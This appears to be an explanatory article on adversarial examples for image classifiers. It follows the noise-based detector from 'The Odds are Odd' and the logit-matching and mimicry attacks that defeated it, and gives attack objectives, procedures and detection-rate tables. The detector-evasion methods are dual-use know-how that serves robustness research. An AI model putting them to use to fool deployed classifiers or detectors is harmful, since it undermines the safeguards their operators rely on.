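# "The Odds are Odd": a statistical detector of adversarial examples and how it was broken

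## Adversarial images and the idea of detecting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a statistical test that detects such inputs by adding random noise to an image and measuring how the classifier's scores shift. They reported catching 99% of altered images on a standard benchmark while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. But Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed that an altered image passes the test if its scores are made to resemble those of an ordinary image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) independently developed a very similar attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

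The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

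Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a tiny change to an image can have a large effect because the effects of changing each input value add up. Take a single unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so with ε at 0.03 the sum shifts by more than 90m, although each value contributes only 0.03 times the size of its weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its expected effect on the sum is zero. Ordinary classifiers therefore tolerate a good deal of random noise but fail under a much less visible change designed to fool them.

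### Logits and the limit on the change

The classifiers discussed here take an input x and give each class i a raw score, the logit z_i(x). The predicted class y is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A classifier's confidence usually means the probability it gives the predicted class.

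Much of what follows depends on differences between logits. The logit margin of the predicted class over another class i is

m_i(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

Under softmax, the predicted class's probability divided by class i's is e raised to the power m_i(x), so a margin of 3 means the classifier rates the predicted class about 20 times as probable as class i. When the margin is zero, the input lies on the decision boundary between the two classes. The "odds" in the title of Roth and colleagues' paper are the inverse of this ratio, so the paper's log-odds are the logit margin with its sign reversed.

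The experiments mostly use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The attacker's changes must be limited, because a large enough change could turn a picture of a truck into a picture of an airplane. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. They write this limit as 8/255 and call it an L∞ bound, meaning that it caps the largest change to any one value but does not limit how many values change. An alternative is to limit the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Roth and colleagues chose 8/255 because it was the smallest limit at which their attack fooled the undefended classifiers on almost every image.

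### Three tools for attackers

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the workhorse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of its kind. It needs a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse at giving x its true class y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. One step of the attack is

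x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).

In plain steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed limit.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed small amount α in that direction.
4. Clip (the Π in the formula) any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, and go back to step 2.

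To steer the image towards a chosen wrong class, the attacker computes the loss with that class as the label and moves the image down the gradient instead of up.

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the classifier errs, as far as the perturbation limit allows. With two classes in contention, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.7 on the decision boundary, where each class has probability one half, and above 9 when the true class's probability has fallen to one in ten thousand. PGD therefore tends to produce images that the classifier gets wrong with very high confidence.

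The Carlini-Wagner attack has a different goal. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. In its L2 form, the attack minimizes

‖x' − x‖² + c · max( max_(i≠t) z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ ).

The left-hand term is the size of the change. The right-hand term is positive while some other class still outscores t. With κ at its default of zero, this term reaches its minimum of zero when t matches the highest score among the other classes. After that, the total can only be reduced by moving back towards the original image, so the search ends just past the decision boundary. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack uses binary search to find the smallest value that still yields an error. Raising κ requires t to outscore the other classes by a wider margin, which produces what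 are called high-confidence adversarial examples.

An attack's loss and its search method can be chosen separately, which makes some results tables confusing. Mądry and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues both ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, setting κ to 50 in some or all of their runs, and labelled the results "CW". Those images lie further past the decision boundary than the label suggests.

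Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a technique for handling randomness when attacking a classifier. If a defense adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient that an attacker computes from one noisy copy may be wrong for the next. An attacker using EOT averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because an adversarial image tends to stop working when it is photographed from a new angle or in different light. They averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and printing errors, and 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. In 100 photographs, a standard classifier classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. EOT estimates the gradient of whatever loss the attacker chooses, so averaging does not help if that loss is wrong for the defense.

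### Correct classification or rejection

A defender can try to make the classifier robust, so that it gives the altered image its right label anyway. The leading method is adversarial training: run PGD against the network during training, and train the network on the altered images with their correct labels. It works to a degree and costs accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on ordinary test images after normal training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. (Roth and colleagues later measured 55.2% under their own PGD attack on the adversarially trained network that Mądry's group had released. The score on ordinary images was again 87.3%, so the difference probably lies in how the two groups ran the attack.)

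The other approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain that researchers turned to detection because most defenses that aimed at correct classification had failed and detection looked easier. A detector does not need to identify what an altered image really shows. It can be added to a trained network, and it harms ordinary use only through false alarms. Roth and colleagues' test requires even less than most detectors, since it needs only the logits.

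Researchers also pursued detection because they hoped that tampering leaves a trace. They looked for it in pixel statistics, in the activity of the network's inner layers, and in how much the prediction changes when the image is blurred or simplified. The noise test also looks for such a trace. But researchers first observed each of these traces in images made by existing attacks, and PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack were not designed to hide them.

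The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign examples, or unmanipulated inputs, that it flags by mistake. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and changing the threshold to catch more adversarial examples generally flags more benign ones too. In Carlini and Wagner's tests of two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%, which is too high for a detector to be useful in practice.

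Even a 1% false positive rate can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in a thousand is adversarial and the detector catches 99% of adversarial images. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999, so about ten in eleven alarms are false.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on the attacker. A threat model states the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defense. The 8/255 limit restricts the attacker's abilities, but most of the difficulty concerns the attacker's knowledge.

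In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. If the defense draws fresh random noise for each input, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draws. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but may be able to send inputs and read the model's answers. Hiding the weights gives only limited protection. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how an attacker can train a substitute model on those answers, attack the substitute, and use the altered images on the real target, where they very often work too.

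An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. For example, someone who has every weight of a classifier and runs ordinary PGD on it, ignoring the detector next to it, has carried out a white-box attack on the classifier but has hardly tested the detector. Carlini and colleagues hold that one must assume the attacker knows the defense, even in black-box settings. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public.

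### The record before 2019

Defenses had a poor record against attackers before the noise test appeared. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were significantly weaker than believed even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each one, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

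One detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked was a second neural network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial examples made without taking it into account. To tailor their attack to the detector, they combined it with the classifier into a single function with an output for each of the ten digits and an eleventh that was the largest exactly when the detector flagged the image. They then ran their usual attack on this function, with one of the digits as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about a tenth larger than when they ignored the detector. They also found that the choice of loss function was critical, because the most obvious one often made a defense look much stronger than it was.

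The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which had claimed white-box security. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so PGD could not follow it, even though images that fooled the network still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the broken gradients with approximations and used EOT where the defense was random. They fully circumvented six of the seven defenses and partly circumvented the seventh. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples. The other two defenses both used forms of adversarial training.

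Roth and colleagues knew this record and cited both studies. Their paper includes a test against an attacker who is aware of the defense and averages over its noise. The dispute that followed was about whether that attacker was the right one, and it ran quickly:

- **February 2019:** Roth and colleagues released the preprint.
- **June 2019:** They presented *The Odds are Odd* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Long Beach, California.
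- **July 2019:** Hosseini and colleagues published the first break.
- **February 2020:** Tramèr and colleagues published the second, in a study that circumvented thirteen defenses.

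## Running the noise test and reading its reported results

Adding random noise to an ordinary photograph of a truck usually lowers a classifier's score for "truck" a little relative to other classes. If an attacker has altered a photograph of an airplane so that it is classified as a truck, the same noise tends to lower the relative score for "truck" much more, mainly in favour of "airplane". Roth and colleagues turned this difference into a test statistic with a threshold. They rejected the simpler idea of classifying the noisy copy and trusting the new label, because unstructured noise strong enough to restore the right label usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much.

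### The procedure

The defender first calibrates the test on ordinary training images. For an image x of class y, a noise draw η and another class i, the fall in the logit margin is

g_i(x, η) = m_i(x) − m_i(x + η).

The class y stays fixed even if the classifier changes its prediction on the noisy copy. The defender computes the mean μ_(y,i) and standard deviation σ_(y,i) of g_i over all training images of class y and all noise draws. Each ordered pair of classes needs its own mean and standard deviation because the classifier confuses some classes more easily than others. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, while ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, has 999,000.

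The defender then tests a new input as follows:

1. Compute the logits of x, and from them the predicted class y and the margin m_i(x) over every other class.
2. Make noisy copies of x. Roth and colleagues used Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli noise in a range of sizes, with 256 draws for each type and size.
3. For each class i, compute the noise statistic, which is the average fall in the margin: d_i(x) = m_i(x) − mean of m_i(x + η).
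4. Standardize it with the calibration values for that pair: s_i(x) = (d_i(x) − μ_(y,i)) / σ_(y,i).
5. Flag the input if s_i(x) reaches its threshold τ_(y,i) for at least one class i.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each type and size of noise, and go by the majority.

The defender has to find the thresholds from data, because the usual normal-distribution cut-offs for z-scores do not apply to the standardized values. The spread σ includes the variation from one noise draw to the next, but step 3 averages most of that variation away, so the standardized values of benign images have a spread below 1.

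Roth and colleagues used a held-out set of benign and adversarial images to choose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate while keeping the false positive rate under 1%. There are 90 thresholds, and many combinations of them meet that limit, so the choice also depends on the adversarial images. The paper describes the test as "completely attack agnostic", which is true of the formula but less true of the thresholds. Roth and colleagues note that they calibrated on L∞ changes and could probably improve their results against L2 attacks by calibrating on L2 changes instead.

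### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers, one type of noise and one pair of classes. Suppose that for images classified as "truck", calibration against "airplane" gave a mean fall of 1 and a spread of 1, and that the threshold is 2.5.

A benign photograph of a truck has a margin of 10 over "airplane". The margin averages 9 across its noisy copies. This drop of 1 equals the calibration mean, so the standardized score is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 and the photograph passes.

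An attacker now uses PGD to make the classifier label an airplane as a truck. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, and the final image has a margin of 40. The margin averages 25 on noisy copies of that image, a drop of 15. The score is therefore (15 − 1) / 1 = 14, and the test flags the image.

Even with noise, "truck" still leads "airplane" by 25, so a defender who checked only the label of a noisy copy would notice nothing. The test catches the image because noise shrinks this lead much more than it does for real trucks.

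### Guessing the true class

The same scores give a guess at what a flagged image really shows. The simplest rule chooses the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

G(x) = the class i with the largest s_i(x) − τ_(y,i),

where the predicted class y itself counts as zero. If no other class reaches its threshold, y has the largest value and the label stands. In the example, "airplane" exceeds its threshold by 11.5, so the rule changes the label to "airplane" unless some other class exceeds its own threshold by more.

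Roth and colleagues got better results by adding an optional second stage. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) for each predicted class, which predicts the true class from all the standardized scores (nine on CIFAR-10). It helped most when several scores were far above their thresholds. All the corrected accuracies they report come from this version, which they trained on images made by PGD. They acknowledged that an attacker could target the second classifier too, but argued that its few inputs, its simplicity and the randomness of the noise would make this much harder.

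### The computing cost

Each noisy copy needs its own pass through the network, so the compute needed for a test grows in proportion to the number of copies. Tramèr and colleagues found two default settings in the released code, one with a single Gaussian noise source and one with ten Gaussian and uniform sources. With 256 draws from each of the ten sources, classifying one image takes 2,560 passes. Calibrating on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at that rate would take 128 million passes, but the defender does this only once per model.

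Roth and colleagues made the test about ten times faster by using only the best combination of noise type and size and by drawing fewer samples. They saw no large drop in performance.

### Why noise partly undoes an attack

When noise makes the classifier less certain about a benign image, the margin of the true class should fall only slightly, because ordinary training already favours stability. Developers often add small amounts of noise during training or use other methods that help a network generalize.

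For altered images, Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit. PGD adjusts thousands of pixel values together to suit one image. Adding noise to the altered image gives the same result as adding the attacker's change to a noisy copy of the original. The attacker tuned that change to the original without noise, so it should work less well on the noisy copy.

Roth and colleagues picture this idea geometrically as an adversarial cone, a narrow region that contains the altered image and is surrounded by the true class. The attack works anywhere inside the cone. Moving further in the attacker's direction does not restore the true class, and in one of their plots its probability stays low even at ten times the distance from the original to the altered image. But random noise moves the image sideways, towards the wall of the cone, which raises the true class's probability.

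They supported this picture with several measurements, mostly on a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10:

- **Distance to the original.** With the usual limit of 8/255, the altered image was on average 0.075 times as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset, or about 13 times closer. Roth and colleagues therefore expected noise to shift it towards its original class more than towards any other.
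- **Distance to the decision boundary.** The nearest boundary was on average 0.37 away (in L2 distance) for altered images and 0.27 for benign ones. The test was therefore not simply picking out images that lie close to a boundary. This holds for PGD images, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary by design.
- **Response to noise.** Under small and moderate noise, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other rival to the wrong label.

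The last measurement also explains why "The Odds are Odd" does not use noise to correct predictions directly. In its experiment, noise never made the true class the most probable one, but the detector requires only a shift towards that class.

### What the mathematics proves

The paper also contains three short propositions about what an ideal attack looks like inside the network. They concern the feature vector φ(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The final layer gives each class i a weight vector w_i, and the logit z_i(x) is the inner product of w_i and φ(x). The noise statistic can then be written as

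d_i(x) = (w_i − w_y) · (mean of φ(x + η) − φ(x)).

In words, it measures how far noise moves the features, on average, in the direction that favours class i over the predicted class y.

Suppose an attacker could change the features directly and wanted to raise a wrong class t over the true class c. The first proposition is that one of the best possible changes points straight along w_t − w_c. This holds because any change splits into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the difference between the two logits, so the attacker can drop it, provided the limit on the change still allows what remains. The second proposition is that no change of features that turns the prediction from c to t can point against this direction.

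Real attackers change pixels, so the third proposition converts a desired change in the features into a change in the pixels, using the transpose of the matrix of derivatives of φ. Under a mild condition, a small enough step of this kind moves the features closer to where the attacker wants them. When the true class scores well above the others, the gradient of the softmax loss gives roughly this step for the best feature direction, so PGD approximates the ideal attack.

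None of the three propositions involves noise, so a network whose adversarial examples were perfectly stable under noise could satisfy them all. They give a reason to look for a trace of the attack along w_t − w_c, but the claim that noise will reveal it is a conjecture about common attacks on existing networks, supported by experiments. This falls short of the abstract, in which Roth and colleagues write that they give conditions under which detection is guaranteed to be effective. In their conclusion, they leave open whether any criterion could certify that the method will protect a given model.

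### Results against ordinary PGD

The main experiments used white-box PGD with 20 steps, and the attacker did not account for the detector. The attacker could change images by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Detection hardly varied between 10 and 1,000 steps.

| Dataset and network | Benign images flagged | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
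| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet 101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet 18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The correction stage also worked well. PGD cut the accuracy of the wide ResNet, a large network from Mądry's group, from 96.2% to 2.6%. With detection and correction, accuracy was 96.0% on benign images and 92.7% on images attacked with PGD. Roth and colleagues did not report corrected accuracies for ImageNet, citing the amount of computation required.

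"The Odds are Odd" notes that adversarial training had kept only 55.2% accuracy under PGD on the same type of network. This comparison makes the noise test look stronger than it is, because PGD attacks the whole adversarially trained defense but does not attack the noise test's detector.

Other researchers had mixed results with their own versions of the test. Hosseini and colleagues developed a classifier-based version and found that it detected altered images better than the original test did.

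In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) found that their version of the test reduced accuracy on benign images by about 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They also tested it against black-box attackers who trained a substitute model on the defense's answers. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, the gain from the test was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

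These figures are weak evidence of how well the original version worked. Mahmood and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 thresholds with PGD images whose pixels had changed by at most 0.005 of the range, about a sixth of the usual limit, and images changed so little are harder to tell from ordinary ones. Their labels are also puzzling, because accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images was 0.3% at the setting marked as a 1% false positive rate and 99.3% at the one marked 80%. Still, their difficulties suggest that the test's low false positive rate depends on careful calibration and may not carry over easily to new data.

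### Results against other attacks

Since Roth and colleagues had trained the correction stage on L∞ PGD images, they checked whether an attacker could escape it by using another method. For this test and the defense-aware one described below, they relaxed the limit on false positives from 1% to 5%. They used the seven-layer network:

| Attack | Benign images flagged | Altered images flagged | Corrected accuracy, benign | Corrected accuracy, altered |
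|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an L2 limit | 1.0% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 4.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 77.9% |

The L2 version of PGD made almost no difference. On the same network, the test had caught 95.0% of ordinary PGD images while flagging 0.8% of benign ones. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught fewer altered images and flagged six times as many benign ones, so the detection rate alone understates the damage.

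Feature squeezing, an older detector that Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, did slightly better than the noise test on the Carlini-Wagner attack. It compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a simplified copy. On CIFAR-10, its reported detection rate against this attack was 100%, with under 5% false positives, and its corrected accuracy was 83%. Against L∞ PGD, it detected only 55%, compared with 99% for the noise test. The two sets of figures come from different networks.

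### The defense-aware test

In the last experiment, the attacker knew about the noise and combined PGD with EOT, averaging the loss at each step over 100 copies of the image with noise drawn from the same source as the detector's.

| CIFAR-10 network | Benign images flagged | Altered images flagged | Corrected accuracy, benign | Corrected accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |
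| Seven-layer network | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| Four-layer network | 4.1% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 56.5% |

Roth and colleagues called these rates remarkably high compared with those of the undefended networks, and the undefended wide ResNet scored only 2.8% under this attack. They also cited an earlier detector that measures how much predictions vary when the defender randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and Wagner had fooled that detector 98% of the time, so its detection rate was 2%, compared with 71.4% for the noise test.

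The results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". On the wide ResNet, the detector missed 28.6% of the altered images, even though the looser limit let it flag over 20 times as many benign images as in the main experiment. The noise test also lost most of its advantage over adversarial training. Its corrected accuracy on altered images was 56.0%, almost the same as the 55.2% that the adversarially trained network scored under plain PGD, though the noise test still kept more accuracy on benign images.

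It is also unclear which attack produced the figures. In the February 2019 preprint, Roth and colleagues describe running PGD on noisy copies of the image and averaging the altered images. In the conference version, they describe averaging the loss inside each PGD run. The second procedure is better suited to finding one change that survives noise, yet the detection rates and accuracies are identical in both versions.

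The conference version adds that Roth and colleagues tried other attacks, including one that followed the gradient through the detection statistic. They found that averaging PGD's loss over noisy copies worked best, but gave no figures for the alternatives.

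## Defeating the test by choosing the right attack objective

When Roth and colleagues attacked the wide ResNet with PGD and EOT, the test still detected 71.4% of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that EOT was suitable but that the attack optimized the wrong loss. They found a better loss by splitting the noise statistic into two terms and working out which term makes each attack detectable.

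### The two terms of the noise statistic

Tramèr and colleagues write the noise statistic for a class i as

d_i(x) = s1 + s2, where s1 = −(mean of m_i(x + η)) and s2 = m_i(x).

For the benign truck in the invented example, s2 is 10, s1 is −9, and the sum is 1. An image passes the test if this sum is small for every class i.

PGD produces an abnormally large s2 because its loss keeps improving as the wrong class's score rises further above the others. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures this overconfidence. In random pairs of one benign image and one image attacked with PGD at 8/255, the benign image had the higher confidence only 2.3% of the time.

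The Carlini-Wagner attack has the opposite problem. It stops just past the decision boundary, so s2 is close to zero, but a little noise pushes the image back across and makes s1 large. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, measured how fragile such images are. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with FAB, which also looks for the smallest successful change. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 raised the network's accuracy on the altered images from 0.04% to 84.37%, but left its accuracy on PGD images at zero.

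Combining PGD with EOT makes the wrong class more robust to noise, which lowers s1. But nothing in the loss keeps s2 at a normal level. A large s2 can be a problem for the attack because noise tends to shrink a very large margin more than an ordinary one.

The invented example shows all of these cases. The calibration mean and spread are both 1, and the threshold is 2.5:

| Image classified as "truck" | Margin without noise | Average margin with noise | Fall | Standardized score | Outcome |
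|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign truck | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | Passes |
| Airplane, PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | 14 | Flagged |
| Airplane, Carlini-Wagner | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Flagged |
| Airplane, PGD with EOT | 45 | 38 | 7 | 6 | Flagged |
| Airplane, logit matching | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

When the attack uses PGD and EOT, the resulting image scores "truck" above "airplane" by 38 even under noise, about four times the lead for the real truck image. The test still flags it because adding noise reduced the lead by 7.

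An attacker therefore needs an image that withstands noise at least as well as an average benign image and on which the classifier is no more confident than usual. Optimizing PGD's loss raises the classifier's confidence, which works against the second requirement. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that an attacker could optimize it perfectly and still fail. Running PGD for longer or averaging over more noise does not fix this, because the loss stays the same.

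They also point out that in logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, confidence and resistance to noise increase together because both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. Zero-mean noise does not change a linear classifier's average margin, so the terms s1 and s2 would cancel for every image and the test would detect nothing. The test can work on a deep network only because the network's margins are curved functions of the input. This curvature varies between inputs, so an attacker can search for an altered image around which the margins behave as they do around a benign one.

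### Matching the logits of a benign image

The attack that Tramèr and colleagues built is short:

1. Choose a wrong class t and a benign image x_t of that class.
2. Compute the logits z(x_t).
3. Use PGD to alter the original image, within the usual limit, so as to minimize ‖z(x') − z(x_t)‖².

If the match were perfect, the altered image would have the same margins as x_t over all nine other classes, so s2 would be normal for every class. The classifier would also label the altered image t, as it does x_t, so the loss needs no separate term for fooling it. On CIFAR-10 the attacker has only ten logits to match and 3,072 input values to adjust. In 2016, Sabour and colleagues had introduced attacks of this type, which copy a network's internal representation of another image instead of aiming only for a label.

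Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 using Roth and colleagues' released code and a perturbation limit of 8/255. It fooled the classifier every time. The test detected 17% of the altered images with one noise source and 10% with ten, although the attack's objective does not include noise. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower rate with ten sources to the thresholds, which the defender has to change to keep the false positive rate fixed.

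They then dealt with s1 by applying EOT to the logit-matching objective, so that the logits also stayed on target under noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. The test therefore flagged benign images more often than adversarial ones, probably because some benign images lie in the tail of the distribution, whereas the attacker can choose a typical image to imitate.

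### The earlier break by Hosseini and colleagues

Hosseini and colleagues had published a very similar attack seven months earlier. They argued that resistance to noise is a "subtle" property of benign images, meaning that a classifier can classify well without it. An attacker can then give an adversarial image this property and still have it misclassified.

Their attack imitates an average instead of a single image. For each class t, they averaged the logits of benign images that the network assigned to that class, once without noise (h_t) and once with it (h'_t). They then used PGD to minimize

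0.25 · ‖z(x') − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖z(x' + η) − h'_t‖.

The left-hand term controls s2, and the right-hand term controls s1. They called this the logit mimicry attack and tested it on a ResNet-56 with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack used 50 PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For comparison, they ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and κ set to 50, with and without averaging over noisy copies. Each attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

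The table shows how many altered images the original statistical test detected. The noise sizes are standard deviations on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

| Noise size | Carlini-Wagner loss, 5% false positives | Same loss with noisy copies, 1% false positives | Same loss with noisy copies, 5% false positives | Logit mimicry, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 29.0% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
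| 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.6% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 58.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 77.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The test caught at most 2.2% of the mimicry images, so flagging 5% of all images at random would have worked better. Hosseini and colleagues' own detector, a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise as input, caught at most 1.6%.

The bottom row supports the analysis of s2. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 pushes over 90% of the pixel values to the ends of the scale and leaves almost nothing of the original image. The average margin under noise must then be nearly the same for every image with a given predicted class, so the test in effect measures s2 alone. It still caught 98.6% of the images made with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which at κ = 50 drives the margin far above normal, but it caught none of the mimicry images, whose margins without noise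 are ordinary.

Averaging over noisy copies had mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as the wrong countermeasure, but it cut detection to 3.6% at a noise size of 0.1 and 1% false positives. This may be partly because their loss stops improving once the margin reaches 50. If the margin reaches 50 both with and without noise, the noise statistic is close to zero even though the classifier is highly overconfident.

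This success depended on the threshold and the detector, however. When the defender accepted 5% false positives, detection rose to 48.8%, so many of the altered images had scores just below the stricter threshold. In the setting where the statistical test caught 3.6%, the neural-network detector caught 74.9%. The attack had made the quantity that the test measures look normal, but the logits as a whole still looked unusual.

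Hosseini and colleagues also reproduced the plots used to show the adversarial cone. The cone appeared for images made with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and at some noise levels the true class became the most probable. For mimicry images the cone disappeared, and the true class was never the most probable. The cone therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker can avoid it.

### Retraining the detector

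Hosseini and colleagues retrained their neural-network detector on the mimicry attack at a noise size of 0.1. It then caught 62.7% of mimicry images at a 5% false positive rate and 26.6% at 1%. So the mimicry images still differed from benign ones in ways the detector could learn, possibly because the attack pulls the logits of every image with the same target class towards the same average, while the logits of real images vary.

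They then gave the attacker access to the retrained detector. The new attack minimized a weighted sum of the mimicry loss and −log(p), where p is the probability that the detector assigns to "benign". It fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 1.7% at a 5% false positive rate.

Finally, they spent 25 rounds attacking the current detector and then training it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial images and 1,000 benign ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made by a fresh attack against it, so retraining gave almost no protection against new attacks.

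Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one network, one dataset and one detector with two hidden layers of 100 units. But there is reason to expect similar results elsewhere, because their detector takes only 20 numbers per image as input, and an attacker who can compute gradients through both networks can adjust those numbers by changing thousands of pixel values.

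*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) acknowledges that logit matching breaks the noise test and reports that the same attack only slightly weakens its own, related detector. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the detector measures how close to linear the network is around the input, and logit matching was not designed to hide that.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* describes a score based on how consistent a classifier's decisions are when the input is perturbed. Its adaptive test used PGD with an added term for stability. Giving that term more weight made the detector fail, but the attack then stopped fooling the classifier and could rarely do both. The experiment covers only one attack objective, and the paper does not claim robustness. The result calls for caution because PGD with EOT had also seemed to face a trade-off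 against the noise test until Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective.

### Attackers who cannot see the weights

Logit matching as described above requires white-box access. Against black-box attackers, Mahmood and colleagues measured average gains of 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. These averages come from one type of attack on the substitute network, a gradient method with momentum, at five levels of access to the training data. They kept both averages in the version published in *Entropy* in 2021.

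In the table, accuracy is the share of altered images on which the attack failed. For the noise test, this includes images that the test flagged.

| Share of training data available to attacker | CIFAR-10 accuracy, undefended | Gain from noise test (points) | Fashion-MNIST accuracy, undefended | Gain from noise test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 10.4 | 47.5% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 59.7% | 16.1 | 13.5% | 2.5 |
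| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5 | 10.7% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 19.6 | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 31.9 | 11.1% | 2.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise test was one of two defenses out of nine that gained more than 25 points against an attacker with all the training data. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that detection helps by limiting the attacker's data. The defense returns no class label for a query it flags, and their attacker discarded those images. They left open whether an attacker could use the flagged images.

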